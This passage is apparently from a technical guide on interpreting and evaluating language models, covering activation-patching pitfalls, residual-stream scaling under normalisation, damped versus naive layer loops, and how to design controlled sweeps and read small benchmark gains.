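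One control is to measure the direct effect, as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning* does. The researcher replaces only the component's own term in the final sum and holds the later layers' outputs fixed, so those layers cannot compensate. Another control is to disable the suspected backup too. If removing component A or B alone lowers the normalised effect by 0.1 but removing both lowers it by 0.8, each can largely compensate for the loss of the other.

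Backups are one case of a broader problem. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the measured effect of one component also includes its interactions with others, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. Closely matched prompts should therefore reduce the problem but may not remove it. Zhang and Nanda found that patching several adjacent layers together produced a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, so a result from such a group measures the effect of the whole group, not of its middle layer.

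Compensation also matters when interpreting a pruned model. If removing a layer leaves the model's answers unchanged, the remaining layers can produce those answers without it, but the removed layer may still have contributed to them in the original model.

### Patches along a single direction

Researchers often copy only part of an activation, such as its component along a direction they think represents a number or a name. This can go wrong even in a tiny network. Suppose the internal state has three numbers, and the output is twice the second plus the third. An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and the output 1, while an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and the output 3. The first number never affects the output, and the second is always zero.

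Suppose we now copy only the part of the second state that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). The states differ by (2, 0, 2), and the part of this difference along that direction is (1, 1, 0). Adding it to the first state gives (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if we had copied the whole second state. But the patch produced this output by changing the second number from 0 to 1, and the network otherwise never uses that number.

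This example follows *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which proposes removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patching again. Here, removing the first number leaves only the second, which is zero in both runs. Patching again therefore has no effect, which reveals the illusion.

The risk is greater when the direction comes from training. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the desired answer, and this search can find a shortcut. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that drove neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways.

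Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of changing any learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. In one small Qwen model, changing a learned direction just before the output moved the answer 2.98 times as far as copying the whole activation did. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. The usual training objective favors such directions because it keeps rewarding larger effects. When they trained distributed alignment search (DAS) to match the whole activation's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

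This comparison does not replace the earlier check. In the three-number network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so comparing the sizes of the effects would not reveal the problem. Researchers also disagree about what such effects mean. Tanyel and Ayvaz report a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that the effects may reveal real but latent causal structure. Such structure could support a claim about what someone can make the model do, but explaining how the model normally computes its answers requires evidence from the activations it normally produces.

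### Effects that hold for one template

A patching result applies to the kind of prompt that produced it, and it can depend even on which word is changed. In the sentence about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda found only one of three known name-copying heads when they changed the second "John". When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost all their methods.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing on separate families of prompts and patching in unrelated states as a control. For the arithmetic example, the evaluator could choose a layer using problems written like "(7 + 5) - 6", then measure the effect on new problems such as "What is 7 plus 5, minus 6?" and on short word problems. Rewording shifts token positions, so the evaluator should define the location by its role, such as "the last number",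 rather than by token count. If copying that activation changes the answer only in the original format, the result may reflect the position of a digit after a minus sign rather than subtraction.

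## What residual scaling changes inside the model

Residual scaling makes an activation larger or smaller, whereas patching replaces it. People use the name "residual scaling" for at least three operations, and one of them does nearly the opposite of what it seems to do. An evaluator who doubles part of the residual stream might therefore be wrong to expect more of whatever the model does there.

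Let $x$ be the vector that enters a layer and $f$ the update that the layer adds to it.

- Scaling the stream replaces $x$ with $cx$ before the layer runs.
- Scaling one layer's update replaces $x + f$ with $x + \alpha f$.
- Scaling a window's joint update treats several consecutive layers as one block and multiplies everything that the block adds by $\alpha$.

### Why a larger stream means smaller updates

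Most current language models are pre-norm transformers. Each layer has two sub-layers, attention and a feed-forward network, and each sub-layer reads a normalised copy of the stream. It then adds its output to the stream itself, which stays unnormalised. A common normalisation, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and applies learned weights. If we multiply $x$ by a positive number $c$, the root mean square also grows by a factor of $c$, so the two cancel:

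$$\text{norm}(cx) = \frac{cx}{\text{rms}(cx)} = \frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)} = \text{norm}(x)$$

(The learned weights are the same on both sides, so we can leave them out.) The layer therefore reads exactly what it would have read anyway and writes the same update $f$. The new stream is

$$cx + f = c\left(x + \frac{f}{c}\right).$$

The next layer normalises this vector, which removes the $c$ outside the brackets but leaves the $c$ dividing $f$. The same thing happens at every later layer, and the final normalisation removes the outer $c$ before the network computes its token scores. Multiplying the stream by $c$ at one layer is therefore equivalent to dividing every later update by $c$ instead. The later layers also receive a different mixture of old and new information, so the content of their updates can change.

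For example, let $x = (3, 4)$ and let the layer write $f = (0, 2)$. Suppose a second layer writes $(2, 0)$ for every input.

| | After the first layer | After the second layer | Same direction as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 6) | (5, 6) | (5, 6) |
| Stream doubled before the first layer | (6, 10) | (8, 10) | (4, 5) |
| First layer's update halved | (3, 5) | (5, 5) | (1, 1) |

After the first layer, doubling the stream gives (6, 10), which points along (3, 5) instead of (3, 6). Halving the layer's update gives the same direction. The two operations differ at the second layer, because doubling the stream also halves the second update relative to the stream.

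Doubling the stream halfway through a model therefore halves the relative weight of everything the second half adds, while multiplying it by 0.5 doubles that weight. Repeated scaling compounds. If an evaluator multiplies the stream by 1.1 at ten successive layers, updates after the tenth have $1/1.1^{10}$, or 39%, of their usual weight relative to what was in the stream at the start.

van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026), in *FPTQuant*, put the same algebra to practical use. They wanted to quantize a model's activations, which is difficult when some tokens have much larger vectors than others. Their method rescales each token's stream to a standard size and multiplies every later update by the same factor. Without quantization, this leaves the model's output unchanged, and the final normalisation makes it unnecessary to undo the scaling at the end. Scaling the stream alone leaves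 out the second half of this procedure, and that omission is what alters the model.

Training can also change the balance between the residual stream and the updates added to it. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to recognise three-dimensional shapes of any size. Normalisation made the input to each sub-layer independent of scale, but the residual connection reintroduced it. The trained model compensated in its second layer by adding attention outputs larger than the vectors already in the stream, so the original scale had little effect. These were two-layer models trained on point clouds, so a language model may balance stream and update differently.

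### Where the cancellation fails

The cancellation is only almost exact, because normalisation in practice adds a small constant $\epsilon$ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. For $x = (3, 4)$ the mean square is 12.5, so a typical $\epsilon$ of one millionth makes no practical difference. It would start to matter at a $c$ of around 0.0003, where the mean square of $cx$ is about as small as $\epsilon$. A negative $c$ reverses the direction of the vector that the layer receives, so the sign of $c$ does not cancel.

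The position of the normalisation matters more. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, write the two standard positions in one equation:

$$z_l = \text{Norm}_{\text{post}}\big(z_{l-1} + f_l(\text{Norm}_{\text{pre}}(z_{l-1}))\big)$$

A pre-norm model has only the inner normalisation, while the original 2017 transformer had only the outer one. The original's sub-layers therefore read the stream at its actual size, so scaling the stream can change what they compute. Scaling the sum of the stream and the update just before the outer normalisation has no effect, but scaling only the update changes the direction of the sum.

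Google's Gemma 2 models normalise each sub-layer's input, and normalise its output before adding it to the stream. If the evaluator multiplies the output by $\alpha$ before the second normalisation, that normalisation removes the factor. The answers will then be identical at every positive setting, and the evaluator may conclude that the model is robust to scaling. The factor has to be applied after the output normalisation, just before the addition.

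Two checks help catch such mistakes. In a pre-norm model, scaling the residual stream after the last layer should leave the output unchanged apart from rounding, while scaling a middle layer's update should change the token scores. If either check fails, the code is probably scaling something else.

### Scaling one update or a whole window

When an evaluator scales one layer's update by $\alpha$, $\alpha = 0$ deletes the layer, $\alpha = 1$ gives the original model and $\alpha = 2$ doubles the update. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 removes the layer gradually, which can show whether an ability fades slowly or fails at some threshold.

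An evaluator can scale a layer with two sub-layers in two ways. The first is to run the layer normally and multiply its total update by $\alpha$ at the end. The second is to multiply the attention output by $\alpha$ as it enters the stream, then do the same to the feed-forward output. With the second method, the feed-forward network receives a stream with an altered attention output, so it may compute something different. The two methods give the same result at $\alpha = 0$ but usually differ at $\alpha = 0.5$.

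The same distinction applies to a window of layers. Let $g(x)$ be the stream after the whole window has run. Scaling the joint update gives

$$x + \alpha\,(g(x) - x).$$

The layers inside the window receive their usual inputs because the scaling applies only to the window's output. Scaling each layer's update separately would change the input of every layer after the first.

Some models learn residual scaling during training. Movahedi and colleagues use $\alpha z + \beta f$, where $\alpha$ scales the stream and $\beta$ scales the update. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, an update keeps only 35% of its size after ten more sub-layers, so older information fades and the stream doesn't grow without limit. Their models have about 7 million parameters and solve puzzles such as sudoku by running the same layers many times. In their tests at the start of training, the activations of pre-norm models without this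 scaling grew with the number of passes. Because their models train with these factors in place, their success isn't evidence that adding similar factors to an already trained model would help.

### Looping changes two things

Running a window twice is a natural way to give a model more computation. Write $F(x) = g(x) - x$ for the window's joint update. A naive loop feeds the output straight back in:

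$$g(g(x)) = x + F(x) + F(x + F(x))$$

The second pass repeats the computation on a new state, but it also adds a second full-sized update to the residual stream. If the two updates are similar, their sum is about twice the update that later layers received during training. In a pre-norm model, a larger residual stream norm also reduces the relative effect of all later updates. If accuracy drops after a naive loop, the extra size may be the cause, so the drop doesn't show that the repeated computation was useless.

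A damped loop takes $K$ smaller steps instead:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}F(x_k)$$

If $F$ stayed the same throughout, these steps would add up to exactly one ordinary update. The loop's effect therefore comes entirely from how $F$ changes along the path.

A made-up example shows the difference. A block takes a single number as input and moves it 40% of the way to 10. In this example, the input is 0.

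| Procedure | Passes through the block | Updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Joint update doubled | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Naive loop | 2 | 4, then 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Damped loop with two half-steps | 2 | 2, then 1.6 | 3.6 |

If 10 is the right answer, the naive loop makes progress towards it. But the later layers of a trained network learned to work with results like 4, and they may handle 6.4 badly. The damped loop stays close to 4 but makes no extra progress. In this example it gives the same result as a single pass with $\alpha = 0.9$, so a change in accuracy under a damped loop could come from slightly rescaling the update. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) therefore describes a damped loop as a finer version of the same update, not as added depth.

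A damped loop can still make progress. Movahedi and colleagues note that an iteration and its damped version have the same fixed points, the states that another pass leaves unchanged. The invented block has a fixed point at 10, and repeated half-steps would eventually reach it. The damped loop above stops short because adding steps makes each one smaller, so together they move the state about as far as one full pass.

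### The argument for smaller steps

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, applied damped loops to finished models without changing any weights. Their argument starts from a differential equation, $dx/dt = F(x)$, which describes a state that moves continuously in the direction given by $F$. Euler's method approximates such a path with straight steps:

$$x(t+h) \approx x(t) + h\,F(x(t))$$

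With a step size $h$ of 1, this is exactly one pass through the window. A naive loop of $K$ passes takes $K$ full steps and ends at time $K$, but the later layers learned from states at time 1. Taking $K$ steps of size $1/K$ also ends at time 1, but follows the curve more closely.

This explains well why naive loops do damage. It is less convincing as a reason to expect an improvement, because the later layers were trained on the result of one large step, including its error. For the invented block, the exact solution at time 1 is 3.3, while one large step gives 4. A layer trained to work with 4 would not obviously work better with 3.3.

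The method partly allows for this with an anchor weight $\beta$, which mixes the ordinary output with the damped one:

$$\text{output} = \beta\,g(x) + (1-\beta)\,x_K$$

At $\beta = 1$ the model is unchanged, and at $\beta = 0$ only the small steps count. With two steps and $\beta = 0.5$, the output works out as

$$x + 0.75\,F(x) + 0.25\,F\big(x + \tfrac{1}{2}F(x)\big).$$

Three-quarters of the update then comes from the original model's update, and the rest comes from running the window on a state halfway through that original update. Describing this as the model thinking twice would be misleading.

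Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that greater numerical accuracy is not what helps. They tried three standard solvers that follow smooth curves more accurately than Euler's method. On 16 tasks, these solvers scored 0.65 to 0.92 points below plain half-steps and slightly below the model with no loop. They conclude that the window does not behave like a smooth differential equation.

They also trained a tiny network whose internal states they could plot. Its mean squared error was 0.015 without a loop, 0.36 with two damped passes and 2.88 with two naive passes. With eight passes, the error was 1.04 with damping and 335 without it. Damping prevented most of the increase in error, but the damped network's error was still far higher than that of the network without a loop.

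### Naive loops, damped loops and window size

The two kinds of loop differ just as clearly in language models. Six naive passes reduced Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average accuracy on the 16 tasks from 55.60% to 37.89%, while the damped loop remained stable with up to 24 steps. Chen and colleagues plot a steady fall for the naive loop, but one of their tables lists a gain of 0.51 points for two naive passes. Another table lists the same gain for two damped steps, so the naive entry may be a mistake.

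*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* found the same weakness in naive loops. With three passes, Gemma 2 2B scored below the original model on Winogrande whichever layers were looped, and sometimes close to chance. Averaging the looped state with earlier states reversed most of the drop in scores and gave the Gemma models small gains on most tests. The results for Llama 3 8B were mixed.

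The size of the window also matters. These are the changes in average accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers, with two damped steps:

| Layers in the window | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 | −27.73 |

In the last row, looping the whole network in half-steps feeds the first layer a state halfway between the network's input and its final output, unlike any the layer received in training. Damping halves the size of each update, but the update may still be useless.

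Chen and colleagues recommend a window centred 45 to 60% of the way through the model, which was best for seven of the nine models they compared. This rule may not hold for newer models. Sukthanker and Cameron searched for the best window in the Qwen3.5 base models, using predictions of held-out reasoning text. Their search selected roughly the first eight layers and predicted that windows in the recommended region would make the models worse.

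In mixture-of-experts models, a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many sub-networks. If the whole window repeats, the router receives a slightly different state on the second pass and may send the token to different sub-networks. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend repeating each layer before moving on to the next. On a set of difficult science questions, this changed the Moonlight model's result from a loss of 1.45 points to a gain of 0.51. However, their largest reported gain for any mixture-of-experts model, 2.30 points, came from repeating the whole window.

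### How strong the reported gains are

The best-known result is for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy rose by 2.64 points to 59.79%. The test has about 12,000 questions, so even if 20% of the answers had flipped, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Other gains amount to only a few questions. The same model's 2.01-point gain on the science test GPQA is nine questions out of 448, and Moonlight's 1.20-point gain on OpenBookQA is six out of 500.

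Chen and colleagues report results for 45 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy rose by more than 0.3 points in 27, stayed within 0.3 points in 12, and fell by more than 0.3 points in six. They say they used one fixed recipe without tuning it for individual cases, but an appendix describes a search for each combination. These searches varied the position and size of the window, the number of steps, the update rule and other settings, with about 720 runs in total, or 16 per combination.

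Such a search can produce gains even if looping has no effect. If each measured change were independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 16 settings would show an average gain of about 1.8 points. The real inflation is probably smaller, since similar settings give similar results and the researchers rechecked the leading candidates on MMLU. In that recheck, one window that had gained 1.33 points on the 16 tasks lost 1.21 on MMLU. Still, the 27 successes out of 45 don't show how often a recipe chosen in advance would succeed.

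A test on Qwen3-30B-A3B avoids much of this problem because the researchers fixed the window before scoring. The main results show gains of 0.19 to 1.14 points on all eight accuracy measures. A fuller table in the appendix also shows a 1.51-point loss on the hardest GPQA questions. That table omits tasks where neither of two looping methods beat the original model, so the overall pattern is weaker than the main results suggest.

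The results by subject also need careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues argue that loops help most with difficult science and mathematics, citing a gain of 5.88 points in college physics for Qwen3-4B-Base, or six questions out of 102. In the same run, average accuracy across all 57 MMLU subjects fell by 0.11 points, and when the average hardly changes, some subjects will rise by chance.

### From multiple choice to written solutions

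Nearly all these gains are on multiple-choice tests. Some use option scoring, so the model writes nothing. On MMLU-Pro the model writes out its reasoning, but Chen and colleagues used a lenient scorer, so part of the gain may come from answer extraction.

Qwen3-30B-A3B's MMLU score rose by 0.79 points with flexible extraction but did not change with exact matching. Oddly, the exact-match score was higher, at 81.75% compared with 66.67%, so the two evaluations probably differed in other ways too.

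Looping also requires a choice about which results to save during generation. A model normally saves results for each token, called keys and values, so that later tokens can use them without recomputing them, but a loop produces several versions. On MMLU-Pro, the gain was 2.64 points when the saved keys and values came from the state before the loop and 1.00 when they came from the state after it. More than half of the 2.64-point gain therefore depended on this choice, which is separate from the number of steps.

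The appendices contain little about other written answers. On MBPP, a set of 500 short programming problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 0.2 or 0.8 points, or one or four more working programs, depending on which values the software saved. The only accuracy result for GSM8K is a fall of 58.91 points when the software saved nothing from the looped layers. That setup is broken because new tokens can't use what those layers computed for earlier ones, so the result can't show the effect of looping itself. Chen and colleagues also timed a working loop on 200 GSM8K problems, which took about 22% longer, but they give no accuracy for those runs.

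The loop slightly improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 7.30 to 7.01. The improvement is good evidence about the model's ordinary language ability but, as in the earlier four-digit example, not about its arithmetic.

*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* tested Gemma 2 on written mathematics. The 2-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 25.0% to between 26.0% and 26.4%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points on each score. The 9-billion-parameter model gained at most 0.06 points.

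Sukthanker and Cameron tested the damped, anchored loop on Qwen3-8B, raising layer passes per token from 36 to 45. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K ($p = 0.06$) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500 ($p = 0.74$). The GSM8K result is suggestive, but its p-value implies that answers to roughly 190 of the 1,319 problems changed between correct and incorrect. At that rate, an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain would require about 2,800 problems, so this test was too small to settle whether the loop helps.

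## Designing a sweep that isolates one change

A naive loop adds computation and also enlarges the residual stream, so either change could cause a gain. If a researcher tries 16 loops and reports the best one, the gain could also be due to luck. A sweep, which is a series of runs that vary one setting and keep everything else fixed, can separate these causes. The evaluator has to make most of the important decisions before the first run.

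### The order of work

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what a window of layers contributes to arithmetic, and plans to multiply the window's joint update by a factor α. The steps are:

1. State the claim, the items that will test it and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Change one factor. Only α varies here, so the window and the point where the code applies the factor stay the same.
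3. Include the value that must reproduce the original model, which is α = 1.
4. Test values on both sides of it, with closer spacing near 1.
5. Use the same prompts, decoding settings, token limit and software in every run.
6. Record the finish rate, repetition, parse rate, answer accuracy and flips at every value.
7. Choose a setting on one set of items and test it on another.

The evaluator starts with the claim because it determines which controls are needed. To support "this window helps the model add", the evaluator can lower α and compare the resulting loss with the loss from an unrelated disturbance. To support "raising α improves the model", the evaluator needs to test on new items, because searching over values of α usually produces an apparent gain. To support a claim that a loop is worth using, the evaluator also needs to compare compute use.

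The run at α = 1 has to pass through the modified code. If the software skips that code when α is 1, the run will match the original model even if the code is wrong. Tiny differences from the original model are normal, because computing $x + (g(x) - x)$ in low-precision arithmetic can round differently from computing $g(x)$ directly. Other alterations have their own neutral values, such as a steering strength of 0 or a single pass through a loop.

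Each run also has to process the prompts in the same batches. Sukthanker and Cameron found that changing which prompts ran together changed accuracy on MATH-500 by up to 1.2 points, even with greedy decoding. For looped models, they also compared generation from saved keys and values with a full recomputation, which catches caching faults that can ruin a looped model's score.

Testing values below and above 1 helps explain a drop in accuracy. If accuracy falls in both directions, the later layers may depend on an update of the usual size. If it falls only below 1, the model depends on the update but still works when it is larger. A gain at 1.2 with none at 1.1 or 1.3 is probably noise.

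Large steps can miss the most interesting values. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive how far a small intervention moves a model's next-token probabilities. If the intervention adds a vector $v$ with strength $s$, then

$$\text{KL} \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\, v^\top G\, v,$$

where KL is the divergence between the old and new probabilities and $G$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Doubling the strength therefore roughly quadruples the change. The formula predicted the measured divergence well when they tried 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128 on four models. In the scaling sweep, the size of the change is proportional to |α − 1|, so by this rule α = 2 disturbs the output 16 times as much as α = 1.25. An evaluator who tests only 0, 1 and 2 may see nothing except heavy damage.

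### Choosing the controls

Each control addresses a different explanation for the result.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Noise of matched magnitude | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect |
| Random steering direction | Any vector of this strength has the same effect |
| Same change at another layer | The effect does not depend on the place |
| Identically trained twin | The extra training caused the gain |
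| Equal compute | Other uses of the same computation help as much |

A matched-magnitude control moves the stream as far as the alteration does, but in a random direction. If the window's update is $F$, scaling it by α moves the stream by $(\alpha - 1)F$. The control keeps the normal update and adds a random vector of length $|\alpha - 1|\,\lVert F \rVert$ at the same layer and token. Several random draws are better than one, because a single draw may be unusually harmful or harmless.

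The noisy stream may still be longer than the scaled one. In a pre-norm model, that alone changes the relative weight of every later update. The evaluator can remove this difference by rescaling the noisy stream to the length the scaled stream would have had.

### Noise in place of a loop

*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* includes a noise control for its averaged loop, which mixes each new state with earlier ones. The control replaces the loop's contribution with random noise of the same magnitude. The results for Gemma 2 2B, in percent, include ARC, which contains school science questions, and HellaSwag, which requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

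| Test | No loop | Averaged loop | Noise | Standard error of each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 68.75 | 69.53 | 68.51 | 1.3 |
| ARC Easy | 80.30 | 80.01 | 79.84 | 0.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 52.82 | 53.41 | 52.65 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 25.02 | 26.00 | 24.79 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | 74.51 | 74.70 | 74.50 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 53.93 | 54.49 | 53.97 | 3.6 |

Every gain from the loop is smaller than one standard error. A paired analysis might detect smaller differences, but it would need the results for individual questions.

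The loop beat noise on all six tests in this model. Across the three models in the study, it scored higher in 14 of 17 comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in one. This is some evidence that the direction of the loop's update matters, not only its size. However, the largest lead was 1.2 points, and the 17 comparisons are not independent because the models answered the same questions.

The researchers describe the gains as modest but consistent. That is reasonable for the Gemma models, but Llama 3 8B scored lower with the averaged loop on three of its five tests. One of these was MMLU, where it scored 34.5% without a loop, not far above chance.

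### Random directions are often too easy to beat

A random vector of the right length may hardly affect the model. Shafran and Geva found that sensitivity is concentrated in a small part of the activation space, and most random vectors lie almost entirely outside it. Their median estimates of the effective number of directions that affect the next token were between 23 and 47 for the four models they tested, or about 1% of the stream's dimensions.

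They then compared random directions with concept directions, which they computed by subtracting the average activation on neutral text from the average on text about a concept. When the vectors had equal length, the output was 90% more sensitive to the concept directions. A steering vector can therefore outperform a random one because the model is generally more sensitive to it, even if the vector has little to do with the intended concept.

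The evaluator can make the test stricter by drawing the control vector from directions along which the model's activations normally vary, or by scaling up the random vector until it changes the next-token probabilities as much as the intervention does. Either control makes it harder to mistake the model's general sensitivity for a specific effect of the intervention.

Repeating the change at other layers tests whether its effect depends on location. Sukthanker and Cameron moved a seven-layer loop through Qwen3-8B in steps of two layers, giving 17 placements that used the same amount of compute. Loops that started in the first seven layers destroyed the model's performance, while those that started at layers 8 to 16 raised average accuracy. Later loops were neutral or harmful. If scaling several unrelated windows of layers reduces arithmetic accuracy by the same amount, the evaluator has no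 reason to single out one of them as the place where the model does addition.

### The strength at which text breaks down

An evaluator can use fluency to limit the range of a sweep. Shafran and Geva tested 11 steering strengths and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate the resulting text. They then found the largest strength that kept average fluency at or above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeated this for thresholds of 0.7 and 0.6.

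Within the 0.8 boundary, interventions mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible. About 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that had ranked in the top 2.5% before the intervention. Random directions produced the same general pattern, so it seems to come mostly from the context. However, the boundary came from text steered with concept directions, so random directions may have stayed fluent at higher strengths.

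This result fits the earlier examples of fluent text with wrong digits. In Llama 3.1, the top 2.5% of the vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens, enough to include all ten digits when the next token is a number. So an intervention could move probability from the right digit to a wrong one without adding an implausible word. Shafran and Geva studied concepts in open-ended text, so they did not test whether this happens in arithmetic.

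A minimum coherence score does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried to make models honest or compassionate despite system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive. They swept layers and strengths, then chose the setting that most increased the desired trait while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence. Adding the same vector to every token still reduced performance on capability tests more than either of two methods that changed only selected tokens. It also caused much more repetition in longer conversations, although the researchers had chosen the settings using single responses.

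They also found that high strengths badly damaged coherence when applied beyond layer 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, just past the best layer for compassion. A strength that is safe at one layer may therefore be unsafe at another, so evaluators who change the layer have to sweep the strength again.

### The same training without the loop

If an alteration involves training, a difference between the changed model and the original could come from the alteration, the training, or both. Comparing the changed model with a control model separates these effects. The control starts from the same weights and trains on the same data in the same order for the same number of steps, but without the alteration, which in this case is the loop.

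Sukthanker and Cameron's experiment with Qwen3-8B shows why this matters. One loop raised the model's GSM8K score from 88.7% to 92.0% without training. They then gave two copies of the model the same light training, one with the loop and one without. Both improved, and the looped copy scored within one point of the other on every benchmark. Light training without the loop therefore gave most of the improvement that the loop had given.

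A loop uses more computation for every token. If a model has $N$ layers and repeats $m$ of them once, the cost per token grows by a factor of

$$c = \frac{N+m}{N}.$$

For a 24-layer model that repeats six layers, $c$ is 1.25. The extra computation could instead be used to let the unlooped model write longer answers. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore compared each looped model with its unlooped twin at the same token limit, and with the most accurate unlooped run that used no more total computation. For the second comparison, they tried token limits of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the default. They picked the best unlooped run using the test items, which favours the unlooped model.

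The main experiment trained Qwen3.5 base models on 100 million tokens of worked reasoning. The table gives average percentage accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, first without the loop and then with it.

| Comparison | 0.8B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin with the same token limit | 44.2 → 48.3 | 82.7 → 82.3 | 86.5 → 85.9 |
| Best unlooped run at equal or lower compute | 45.1 → 48.0 | 83.4 → 82.5 | 86.4 → 85.9 |
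| The same, with budget forcing on both | 54.8 → 57.3 | 88.2 → 87.7 | 90.2 → 90.2 |

The loop helped only the smallest model. All three differences at 0.8 billion parameters had p-values below 0.001, and the loop was ahead in all four training runs. None of the differences at 4 or 9 billion parameters was significant.

### Ending the reasoning in time to answer

Budget forcing ends the model's reasoning when it reaches a set number of tokens, leaving room for an answer. Sukthanker and Cameron ended the reasoning 512 tokens before the overall limit. The rule needs no extra computation per token.

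Without budget forcing, the unlooped 0.8B model finished 72% of its GSM8K responses and 44% of its MATH-500 responses. Budget forcing alone raised its average accuracy from 44% to 54%, above the 48% that the looped model reached without it. An evaluator who compared only the two runs without budget forcing might have concluded that repeating layers improved reasoning, even though a simple stopping rule raised the score more.

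Giving budget forcing to only one model would have been just as misleading. The loop would appear harmful if only the unlooped model had it, and would appear to add about 12 points if only the looped model did. With budget forcing on both, the looped model scores 57.3% and the unlooped model 54.8% at equal compute.

Other evidence suggests that the loop did more than help the small model finish. On GSM8K questions that both models completed without budget forcing, the looped model was right 79.1% of the time and its twin 75.6%. This avoids the earlier problem of comparing the models on different questions, but it excludes questions that either model failed to finish.

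With budget forcing on both models, the remaining advantage appeared on GSM8K but not on MATH-500, where the p-value was 0.77. In one training run, reserving 1,024 tokens for the answer instead of 512 made the difference non-significant at the default limit, though the difference remained at higher limits. Many MATH-500 responses ran out of tokens even with budget forcing, so whether a response finished may still have affected those scores.

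Giving only one model extra training could also have led to the wrong conclusion. With budget forcing on both models, an unlooped 0.8B model with three times as much fine-tuning data beat the original looped model by 60.1% to 56.5%. But after the looped model received the same additional training, it led by 64.1% to 60.1%. The evaluator therefore has to give both models every improvement in training or decoding, including those introduced after the main experiment.

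### Why the larger models did not improve

A loop cannot raise accuracy much if a model already answers nearly every question correctly, so Sukthanker and Cameron trained the larger models for longer and added AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The 9B model scored 6 to 13 points higher than the 4B model on these tests, so there was room to improve.

Across all five tests, the 4B model averaged 59.7% both with and without the loop. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a 1.1-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. The researchers estimated that a loop would have to add about 2.5 points to match the benefit of spending the same computation on a larger model. They based this on the 7.9-point difference between the 4B and 9B models and assumed that accuracy grows with the logarithm of compute. The estimate is rough, but it is well above the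 top of the interval.

The evidence at 9B is weaker because the longer training experiment had only one run per model. Average accuracy fell from 67.6% to 66.3% (p = 0.16). The researchers do not know why the 0.8B model benefited but the 4B model did not.

One training method rewarded the 4B model when a second pass made the correct answer more likely. Using it after the reasoning training left accuracy at 51.0%, compared with 60.3% for a control with the same training and no loop. Accuracy fell further with each extra pass. The method made little difference when applied before the reasoning training.

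More training through the loop improved results but did not make the loop efficient. After about 500 million tokens of continued pretraining on ordinary text, the looped 0.8B and 4B models predicted held-out text better than their twins. But the looped 0.8B model did not overtake a twin given the same training compute within the 5.2 billion tokens tested. These findings apply to loops added late with modest training. Sukthanker and Cameron cite models that learned to loop during pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, and those models do become more accurate with extra passes.

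Whether it matters that a looped model loses at equal compute depends on the claim. A looped model that beats its unlooped twin can be useful on a phone with little memory, even if a larger model would use computation better on other hardware. Looped Qwen3-8B scored 76.6% on MATH-500, while Qwen3-14B scored 80.2% and took about a third longer. This comparison is relevant to choosing a model, but it does not show whether the repeated pass helped.

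### Lower perplexity from lower confidence

Some loops improve perplexity by making the model less confident, without improving its predictions. The invented yes-or-no model from earlier is right 90% of the time but always assigns a probability of 0.99 to its chosen answer, for a perplexity of 1.60. Raising the temperature until that probability falls to 0.90 lowers the perplexity to 1.38 without changing which answers are most probable.

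When Sukthanker and Cameron searched for loops in Qwen3-1.7B, the loop with the best plain perplexity lowered it by 17.1%, but raising the temperature of the original model lowered it by 27.4%. They then compared the two models, each at its best temperature. The looped model's perplexity was 12.2% worse, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 59.2%, compared with 68.2% for the original.

Their remedy is to fit a temperature to every candidate before comparing perplexities:

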